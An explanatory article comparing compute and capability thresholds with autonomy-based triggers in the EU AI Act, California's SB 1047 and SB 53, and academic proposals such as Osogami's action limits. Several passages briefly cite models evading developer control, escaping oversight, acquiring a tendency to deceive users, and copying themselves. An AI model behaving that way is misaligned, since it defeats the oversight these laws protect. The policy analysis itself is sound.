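# Compute and capability thresholds versus autonomy as the trigger for AI regulation

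## What brings an AI model under the EU and Californian rules

Several governments now impose special duties on companies that build the most advanced AI models, and each law must define which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, both rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. So did SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. A law could instead be triggered by how much an AI system may do without a person's approval. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about which test better identifies dangerous cases, and the question has become more practical as companies let models run code and spend money on their own.

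### Compute, capability and autonomy

The AI models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, images or other output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time someone runs it, including any reasoning it does before answering.

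Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone lets it. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a human approving its steps, and it depends on both the model's abilities and the permissions people give it. Suppose a firm uses a model as a chatbot in its accounts department. A clerk pastes in an overdue invoice, the model drafts a reply to the supplier, and the clerk decides whether to send it. The firm then connects the same model to its mailbox and bank account and tells it to keep the suppliers paid. The model now reads each invoice as it arrives, checks it against past orders and pays it. It has become the core of an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, usually with software tools.

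The model's parameters and training compute are unchanged, but the firm can now lose money to a forged invoice before anyone has looked at it. The firm could also choose an intermediate setting, such as requiring the clerk's approval for payments above €1,000. Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and the deployer (the company that puts the system to use) can change it in an afternoon, while the developer, which trained the model, may never find out.

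Training compute is largely settled by the time a model goes on sale, and outsiders can often estimate it from two published numbers. The usual rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Training then takes about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

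6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and California's after about 41 trillion. The estimate covers only the main training run, so the true total is higher if the developer trains the model further.

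### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the rules for an AI system depend on how risky it is, while the rules for a general-purpose AI model depend on what the model can do (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025). A model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission, the EU's executive, includes models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

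The basic duties of providers, as EU law calls developers, apply to every general-purpose model and include technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of them. Their providers must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties but from none of the heavier ones.

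*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets out two ways a model can be classed as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under paragraph 1(b), the European Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

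The compute figure appears only in paragraph 2, which presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Formally, the legal test is therefore capability, and compute is rebuttable evidence of it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties end once it informs the provider. If it disagrees, those duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

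For models near a compute threshold, it matters which computation counts. According to the European Commission's edition of *Recital 111*, the total includes computation for any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data) and generating synthetic data. Running a model to write training material for another model therefore counts, but customers' use of the finished product does not. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Connecting a model to a mailbox and a bank account requires no training, so the firm in the example above would remain a deployer and the compute total would not change.

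Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, without the full legislative procedure, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission has noted that it could change the figure, add further thresholds, or both. The figure was still 10^25 in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the year's amendments, and on the Commission's website in late November. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

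Autonomy enters through the second route, designation by the Commission. Annex XIII, which the site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists the criteria the Commission must take into account:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- in point (e), benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to";
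- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that a model's level of autonomy or its tool use "can be decisive" in designation. It also says that AI agents are not a separate category under the Act, because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

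The Commission can consider a model's autonomy, but only as one kind of evidence that the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It must make that finding to designate the model, so a less capable model with broad permissions would not clearly qualify. Designation applies to the model and binds its provider, whatever permissions a deployer has granted. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP, although there is little public information about this.

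Once a model is in the class, its provider has to consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when managing risk. The Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, sets out how to do this.

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its use, regardless of how much compute went into the model inside it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling safety components in transport. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, so how work is divided between person and machine can affect whether the rules apply. But an agent that pays a company's invoices isn't high-risk even if nobody supervises it, because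 that use is outside the listed areas. It may still have to disclose that it is an AI when it writes to people.

These use-based rules are also the part of the Act that the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed in July 2026, through their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

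The EU did not delay its rules for model providers. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU will therefore enforce duties that depend on a model's capability for more than a year before most of the duties that depend on its use begin.

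### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's first attempt, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset both compute thresholds by regulation each year, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

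Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release or commercially use the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, and companies running large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. If a violation caused injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

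Several of the bill's duties referred to autonomy, although autonomy did not determine which models the bill covered. Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model that acted "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also treated giving a model access to tools as a "post-training modification", and required the developer's protocol to describe how its tests dealt with the risks of such modifications. A developer of a covered model would therefore have had to consider the accounts-department agent in advance, while a developer whose model fell just under the threshold would not.

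Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill took no account of where and how a system is deployed (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*).

### SB 53 and its New York counterpart

Newsom signed a lighter law exactly a year later. The enacted text, reproduced in the legal archive behind AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the test of training cost. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more operations than that. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. On the estimate above, Meta would have to train Llama 3.1 405B for roughly 6.4 × 10^25 more operations before it became a frontier model.

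The law calls anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

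Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Committee staff at the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, and the law then requires it to do what it said. Only large frontier developers face penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

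Autonomy is most visible in the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user". The oversight wording is stricter than in SB 1047, which also covered conduct with "limited" oversight, and the threshold for damage is twice as high.

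SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer that uses a new model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report for it. Large frontier developers must still assess the catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. They must send a summary of any such assessment to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office. This may be the law's most important duty for autonomy, since a developer can give an unreleased model wide permissions inside its own systems without any customer knowing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the duty works.

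California's 10^26 threshold is harder to change than its European equivalent. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes that SB 53 mirrors a bill that New York's legislature had already passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It also applies to large developers of frontier models, but it requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

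All three main measures also include "autonomy" in their basic definition of artificial intelligence, as something that varies from system to system. The definitions set no minimum level of autonomy, so this criterion doesn't exclude any system. The right-hand column shows where autonomy has some legal effect.

| Measure | What triggers duties | Where autonomy appears |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation by the Commission | A criterion for designation (Annex XIII, point (e)); part of the provider's risk management |
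| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Definition of critical harm; reportable incidents; testing for the risks of added tools |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Definition of catastrophic risk; assessments of risk from internal use |

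## The case for thresholds on compute and capability

Supporters of compute thresholds want an easy way to decide which models deserve close examination, early enough for a regulator to act on the answer. They do not usually believe that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The examination would include a model's autonomy, along with its skill at hacking or biology.

### Compute as a first filter

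A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because it has already planned the number of parameters and training tokens. It cannot know the model's test results until the model exists, or its number of users until people use it. A law that relies on compute can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the model against theft.

Training compute also roughly tracks general capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, sets out the evidence. As developers increase compute along with parameters and data, a model makes steadily fewer errors in predicting text it has not seen, a pattern known as a scaling law. Its practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, then jumped well above chance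 at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that gives no marks for a nearly correct sum can make gradual progress look sudden. In either case, a developer training at an unprecedented scale can't be sure what the model will be able to do. This uncertainty is a good reason to test the model, but it also makes it hard to say at what level of compute any particular danger begins.

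Training a frontier model costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialised chips, so universities and most start-ups fall below a compute threshold without needing an exemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

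Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the news site Transformer combined these points into a two-stage system in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. Regulators would set the compute threshold just above the current generation of models. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon, carrying out cyberattacks or copying itself. Only the results of those tests could lead to restrictions, and if a new generation proved harmless, regulators would raise the threshold. Without a threshold, Transformer argued, every new model would need tests that many start-ups could not afford. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise consider training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny.

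The EU and California each follow this design only in part. The EU's heavier duties begin at the threshold unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and California does not specify any test result that would stop a release.

A compute threshold can also miss models that matter. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models. This weakness is more serious in autonomous systems, because an attacker who hijacks an agent in an accounts department can make it send them money rather than just produce bad text.

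### Duties before anyone adds tools

Supporters also see autonomy as a reason to regulate early. Once a model is on sale, any customer can connect it to a mailbox, a bank account or a company's servers. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can do this without the developer knowing. A regulator that waits until deployers have decided what the model may do might have to find thousands of deployers, few of whom will be able to examine the model properly. The developer can test the model with tools attached before releasing it.

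Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked at the White House and then OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan reject compute thresholds but support part of this reasoning. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that during training a model may acquire a tendency to deceive people, and that its users, who might be the ones deceived, would generally have little ability to detect this.

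This is a strong argument for placing duties on developers before release, but a weaker one for using compute to choose which developers, because a customer can connect a model trained with 10^24 operations to the same bank account. To justify the threshold, supporters must also hold that the most serious harms require the most capable models.

Supporters of thresholds also argue that rules based on use or risk would regulate far more people. In *Ninety five theses on AI*, the policy researcher Samuel Hammond calls compute thresholds "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets" as a temporary way to single out the leading laboratories. Hammond writes that rules about "use" or "risk" often have "a far broader regulatory scope", as in the EU AI Act, even though they sound friendlier to markets. Hammond does not give numbers, but only a few companies train frontier models, while almost any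 employer, bank or school might use one.

A Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how broad such rules can become. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit, insurance or education. It also counted minor steps towards a decision as decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company advertising a job on social media might therefore have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Legislators could have avoided part of this problem by limiting the bill to final decisions. A law on autonomy could similarly cover only agents that spend money or change important records without approval. It would still apply to many more organisations than a law about frontier developers, unless the list of covered actions was very short.

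### The California Report's comparison of thresholds

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice. They responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which compares four things a threshold could measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the answer is available | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
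| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models, and catches large firms that are only trying out AI |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Ignores how people distribute and use the model |
| The model | Results on tests of hacking ability | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | After deployment | Developers may not have the data, especially for open models |

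The default advice is to choose a measure that matches the law's purpose. If lawmakers fear that criminals will misuse a particular ability, they should test models for that ability. If they fear widespread disruption, they should look at how widely people use a model and for what.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone. Models that produce text, images and video need very different amounts of it, and more efficient training methods quickly make any threshold out of date. Developers are also moving computation from training to use. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, makes it harder to decide which compute to count. If lawmakers use compute at all, the group thinks it may work best as an initial filter, which Transformer also proposed.

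Autonomy is not one of the four categories. It would fit best under impact, which covers the type of use as well as the amount, so it would have the same timing problem. A law can't require precautions during training based on permissions that a customer will grant a year later. The group also warns against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, which led to widespread non-compliance with an earlier New York law on AI. An autonomy threshold would risk the same problem, since often only the deployer knows what it has allowed an agent to do.

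### Measuring capability directly

Under the AI Act, compute only creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, so regulators could try to measure those capabilities directly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They cover subjects including compute thresholds, modified models and market reach. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a way to turn test results into a single score. Their proposal is not the Commission's position.

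They start with a table of results for more than 30 models on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They rescale each benchmark so that the results are comparable, and then apply principal components analysis. This statistical method finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the authors treat this combination as a measure of general capability. In their worked example, each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. A model's score is the sum of its four results, each multiplied by the weight shown here, minus 5.25:

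| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the cut-off. In the paper, the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model that got 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 45% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would score about 0.86, below the cut-off. If it got 50% on GPQA-diamond instead, it would score about 1.02, above the cut-off.

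None of these four benchmarks tests a model as an agent. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend two that do, both shortened to save money, but leave them out of the worked formula: SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software, and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Adding them would measure how well a model acts when it has tools, which is relevant to autonomy, but not what deployers permit it to do. Hobbhahn and colleagues also think developers might find it easier to understate results on agent tests than on question-and-answer tests. They propose counting the regulator's result if it is substantially better than the developer's using the same methods.

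Direct measurement would still require updates. The paper says that leading models might already have mastered HumanEval by May 2025, and it recommends revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. It would limit the cost by exempting models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro from further tests. This partly answers Transformer's concern about start-ups, although tests for specific dangers cost more than general benchmarks. But benchmark scores are available only after training, so a regulator that wanted duties to apply earlier would also need compute or some other advance estimate.

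### Arbitrary numbers that age

Critics have long complained that the figures are arbitrary. The AI company Cohere published a paper in 2024 on whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that they do at 10^26. Most supporters of thresholds would accept this criticism. Legal thresholds often draw a sharp line across a risk that rises gradually. US law, for example, treats a bank as systemically important once it has $250 billion in assets.

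A more serious problem is that the meaning of the number changes over time. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government ask a court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, including by escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Safety advocates thought the bill made dangerous models too hard to stop.

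David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thought the draft, which set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, covered too many companies. The leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, about 100 times as much. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Later, on 30 November, he argued that small developers would find the costs harder to absorb than large ones, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

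Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls a hundredfold behind in about three years. It is less clear that the threshold would reach most of Silicon Valley, because many start-ups build on other companies' models and don't train large ones.

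Raising the threshold as the frontier advances creates the opposite problem, because it would exempt models as capable as those the threshold was first meant to cover. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms improve performance as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. At that rate, performance that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, a sixteenth as much.

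The EU and California have both planned for updates to their thresholds, but neither has changed them yet. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, while California's annual reviews of SB 53, which begin in 2027, can only lead to recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the annual review. The debate remains open in California, where *Trust but Verify* (2026), a follow-up to the California Report, lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in carrying out the law.

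These procedures can update an outdated threshold, but officials still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. They should raise it as the frontier advances if the aim is to examine new abilities. If the aim is to control abilities already known to be dangerous, they may have to lower it as developers learn to produce those abilities with less compute.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

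Ball focused on this dilemma in a 2024 essay, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He also argued that compute is a poor thing to regulate because companies already want to use less of it. Banks generally want to grow, even if growth brings stricter rules, but an AI developer that gets the same result with less compute saves money and may also escape the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a similar worry about SB 53, that companies will stay just under 10^26 FLOP or reorganise to fall below its $500 million revenue threshold.

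Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. In their illustrative wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Its duties would apply to all the company's frontier work, including how it protects trade secrets, vets staff and uses its own models. The company would regularly report new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, so regulators would not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. They would also avoid disputes over whether failed training runs count towards the total.

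The dollar figure is no less arbitrary than 10^26, but the authors expect it to need fewer changes, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They think courts could deal with firms that split themselves up to stay below the threshold, as courts already do in banking and labour law. The California Report's warning about developer-level thresholds applies only partly, because spending on AI research is a better guide than the number of employees. A spending threshold could still miss a small company with an efficient and powerful model.

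Company-based regulation handles some forms of autonomy better than a compute threshold does. It would apply if a developer let an unreleased model trade on financial markets, or ran hundreds of small models together as agents, even if no single model crossed the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that a developer might have to disclose that it has decided to build an existing model into a new system, if this was likely to add substantial capability or risk. Giving a model new tools could then trigger a duty to disclose, even without further training. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but only after they have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.

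The proposal still does not use autonomy to decide whom it covers. It would cover a company that spent $2 billion developing a chatbot with no tools, but not one that spent $50 million on agents that move money. It also would not cover the firm that gave an agent its bank details, since that firm does no AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge part of this gap, writing that they do not have "any very good answer" for serious risks from systems behind the frontier.

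## The case for rules on autonomy and deployment

Critics of compute thresholds often start with the systems behind the frontier, which the thresholds miss. They make two separate arguments that people tend to conflate. One is that rules should depend on where an organisation uses AI, such as in a hospital or a benefits office. The other is that rules should depend on how long, or how freely, an AI system acts without a person. These tests can lead to opposite results. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter who reads every application has little autonomy, but it works in a sensitive setting. An agent that pays a firm's invoices has a lot of autonomy, but the EU AI Act does not treat its setting as high-risk.

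### Rules that follow the setting

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom argued that regulation should take into account where and how a model is used. He described the key question as whether to regulate by the cost and computation behind a model, or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, he argued, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it worked in a high-risk environment, was involved in critical decisions or used sensitive data.

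Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model and did not mention human approval. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. SB 53, which he did sign, still relies on a compute threshold, and its requirements do not depend on where a model is deployed. It addresses his complaint about strict standards mainly by requiring less of developers.

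In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) also argue that a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one that never leaves a research lab. They compare this to driving, where experienced drivers taking large Ford pickups down a narrow street at 10 mph are less dangerous than inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph. They add that bias, invented facts and disinformation all arise in models far below the thresholds.

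They also consider how well the training data suits the use to be part of context. A model trained mostly on medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and they think further training cannot fully correct this. They want developers to disclose where their data came from, how old it is and what it covers. An industry body or government testing centre could then rate models for particular uses, much as the video-game industry rates games. They would keep compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

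A Dutch case shows how much harm a system can do without frontier-scale computing. The tax authority's automated scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud, and the authority then recovered debts from them in a way that did serious long-term damage (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). A parliamentary committee reported on the affair in December 2020, when no AI model had come close to 10^25 FLOP. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence.

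Cases like this are a good reason to have rules for benefits offices and hospitals, but a weaker reason to drop compute thresholds, because SB 1047 and SB 53 address mass casualties and very large losses. Someone who uses a general-purpose model at home to plan a cyberattack is not in a setting that a regulator would have listed. The two kinds of rule can coexist, as they do in the EU.

### Osogami's limit on autonomous actions

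In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, argues for regulating autonomy directly. He is concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. He considers training compute a poor guide to agents that gain much of their ability from computation during use. He would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in, and the limit would apply regardless of how the agent was built.

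Research on safe agents usually describes the world as a series of states and marks some of them as unsafe. A warehouse robot, for example, must never be in a state where its arm is moving and a person is within reach. Osogami thinks this approach is impractical for existential risk. An agent in the open world observes only a small part of its surroundings, and nobody knows which features of the world would signal an approaching catastrophe.

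An agent's actions are easier to regulate because its designers decide which ones it can take, and the agent can record each one. The designers can leave out any action that could be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger is that a long series of ordinary actions could gradually change the world until a normally safe action becomes dangerous.

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. In the simplest version of his rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable from any normal starting state of the world. For example, agents may take 1,000 actions in a row if sequences of up to 999 have proved very safe. If they then work at that limit for long enough without trouble, it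 can rise to 1,001.

The justification is an argument from similarity. Suppose a function g measures how dangerous a sequence is, and a sequence is acceptable when g is zero or less. Nobody knows g, but Osogami assumes that it changes by no more than the distance between two sequences, which here is the difference in their lengths. Let z₀ be a sequence known to be safe with a margin of ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε. For any new sequence z within a distance of ε from it:

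g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + distance(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

The new sequence is therefore acceptable. With ε = 1, a single extra action may use up the whole margin. Osogami points out that a compute threshold can rest on the same reasoning. If models trained with 10^24 FLOP have proved very safe, a regulator might allow 10^25, one power of ten higher. Both arguments assume that danger does not jump, and he says that only empirical study can support this.

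Agents that work together need a joint count of their actions. Otherwise one agent could take 900 actions and hand its results to another, which could take 900 more. Osogami would connect their actions in a graph that shows how each agent's work feeds into the others'. A graph of N actions would be acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions were strongly acceptable. A central controller could keep the count. Without a controller, the agents would have to report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents that contribute to the same outcome by chance.

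Before deployment, the developer or deployer would file three things with a regulator:

- **Action space:** the actions the agent may take on its own.
- **Autonomy limit:** the longest sequence it may carry out before a human must intervene, and how the company counts actions.
- **Safety evidence:** test results and operating records showing that shorter sequences are safe.

The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment, with different limits for different types of agent. An agent would track its own actions and shut down at the limit, and companies that evaded the rule would face penalties. Osogami would still use training compute as one part of a broader system of regulation.

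### What counts as an action

Suppose the agent in the accounts department has a limit of 100 actions, and it writes a script that corrects 500 supplier records. If each run of a script counts as one action, the agent could run 100 scripts like this and change 50,000 records before anyone had to check its work. If each corrected record counts as one action, the agent would have to stop after 100 records, a fifth of the way through its first script.

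The definition also determines how much evidence the firm needs. A firm can finish the job with a limit of 1 if it counts script runs, but if it counts corrected records, it needs a limit of 500 and evidence that every sequence of up to 499 corrections carries very low risk.

Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other software, and ignoring small internal steps, such as generating each word. That would favour counting all 500 corrections. But he leaves the definition to developers and deployers, and lists which actions to count as an open question. He expects companies to define actions so that their agents can do useful work. That aim also gives them a reason to define actions broadly, so the regulator would have to set the counting rules itself or check every filing closely.

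His stricter reply is that an agent is unfit for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. An agent that can write and run any code would probably fail this test, so applying it strictly could keep most coding agents off the market. That would be a far greater restriction than a limit on the length of their work.

### Does length track danger?

Osogami argues that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including more dangerous ones, though he concedes that sequence length is "not a direct proxy for risk". The argument is true of a single agent with a fixed set of actions, but it does not help much in comparing different agents.

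*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes how much an agent does without people from what it can affect. For example, an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run for a very long time at little risk, because it cannot alter any official record. By contrast, even a single payment or final legal filing can be hard to undo. Safin and Balta stress that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action itself, regardless of who approved it.

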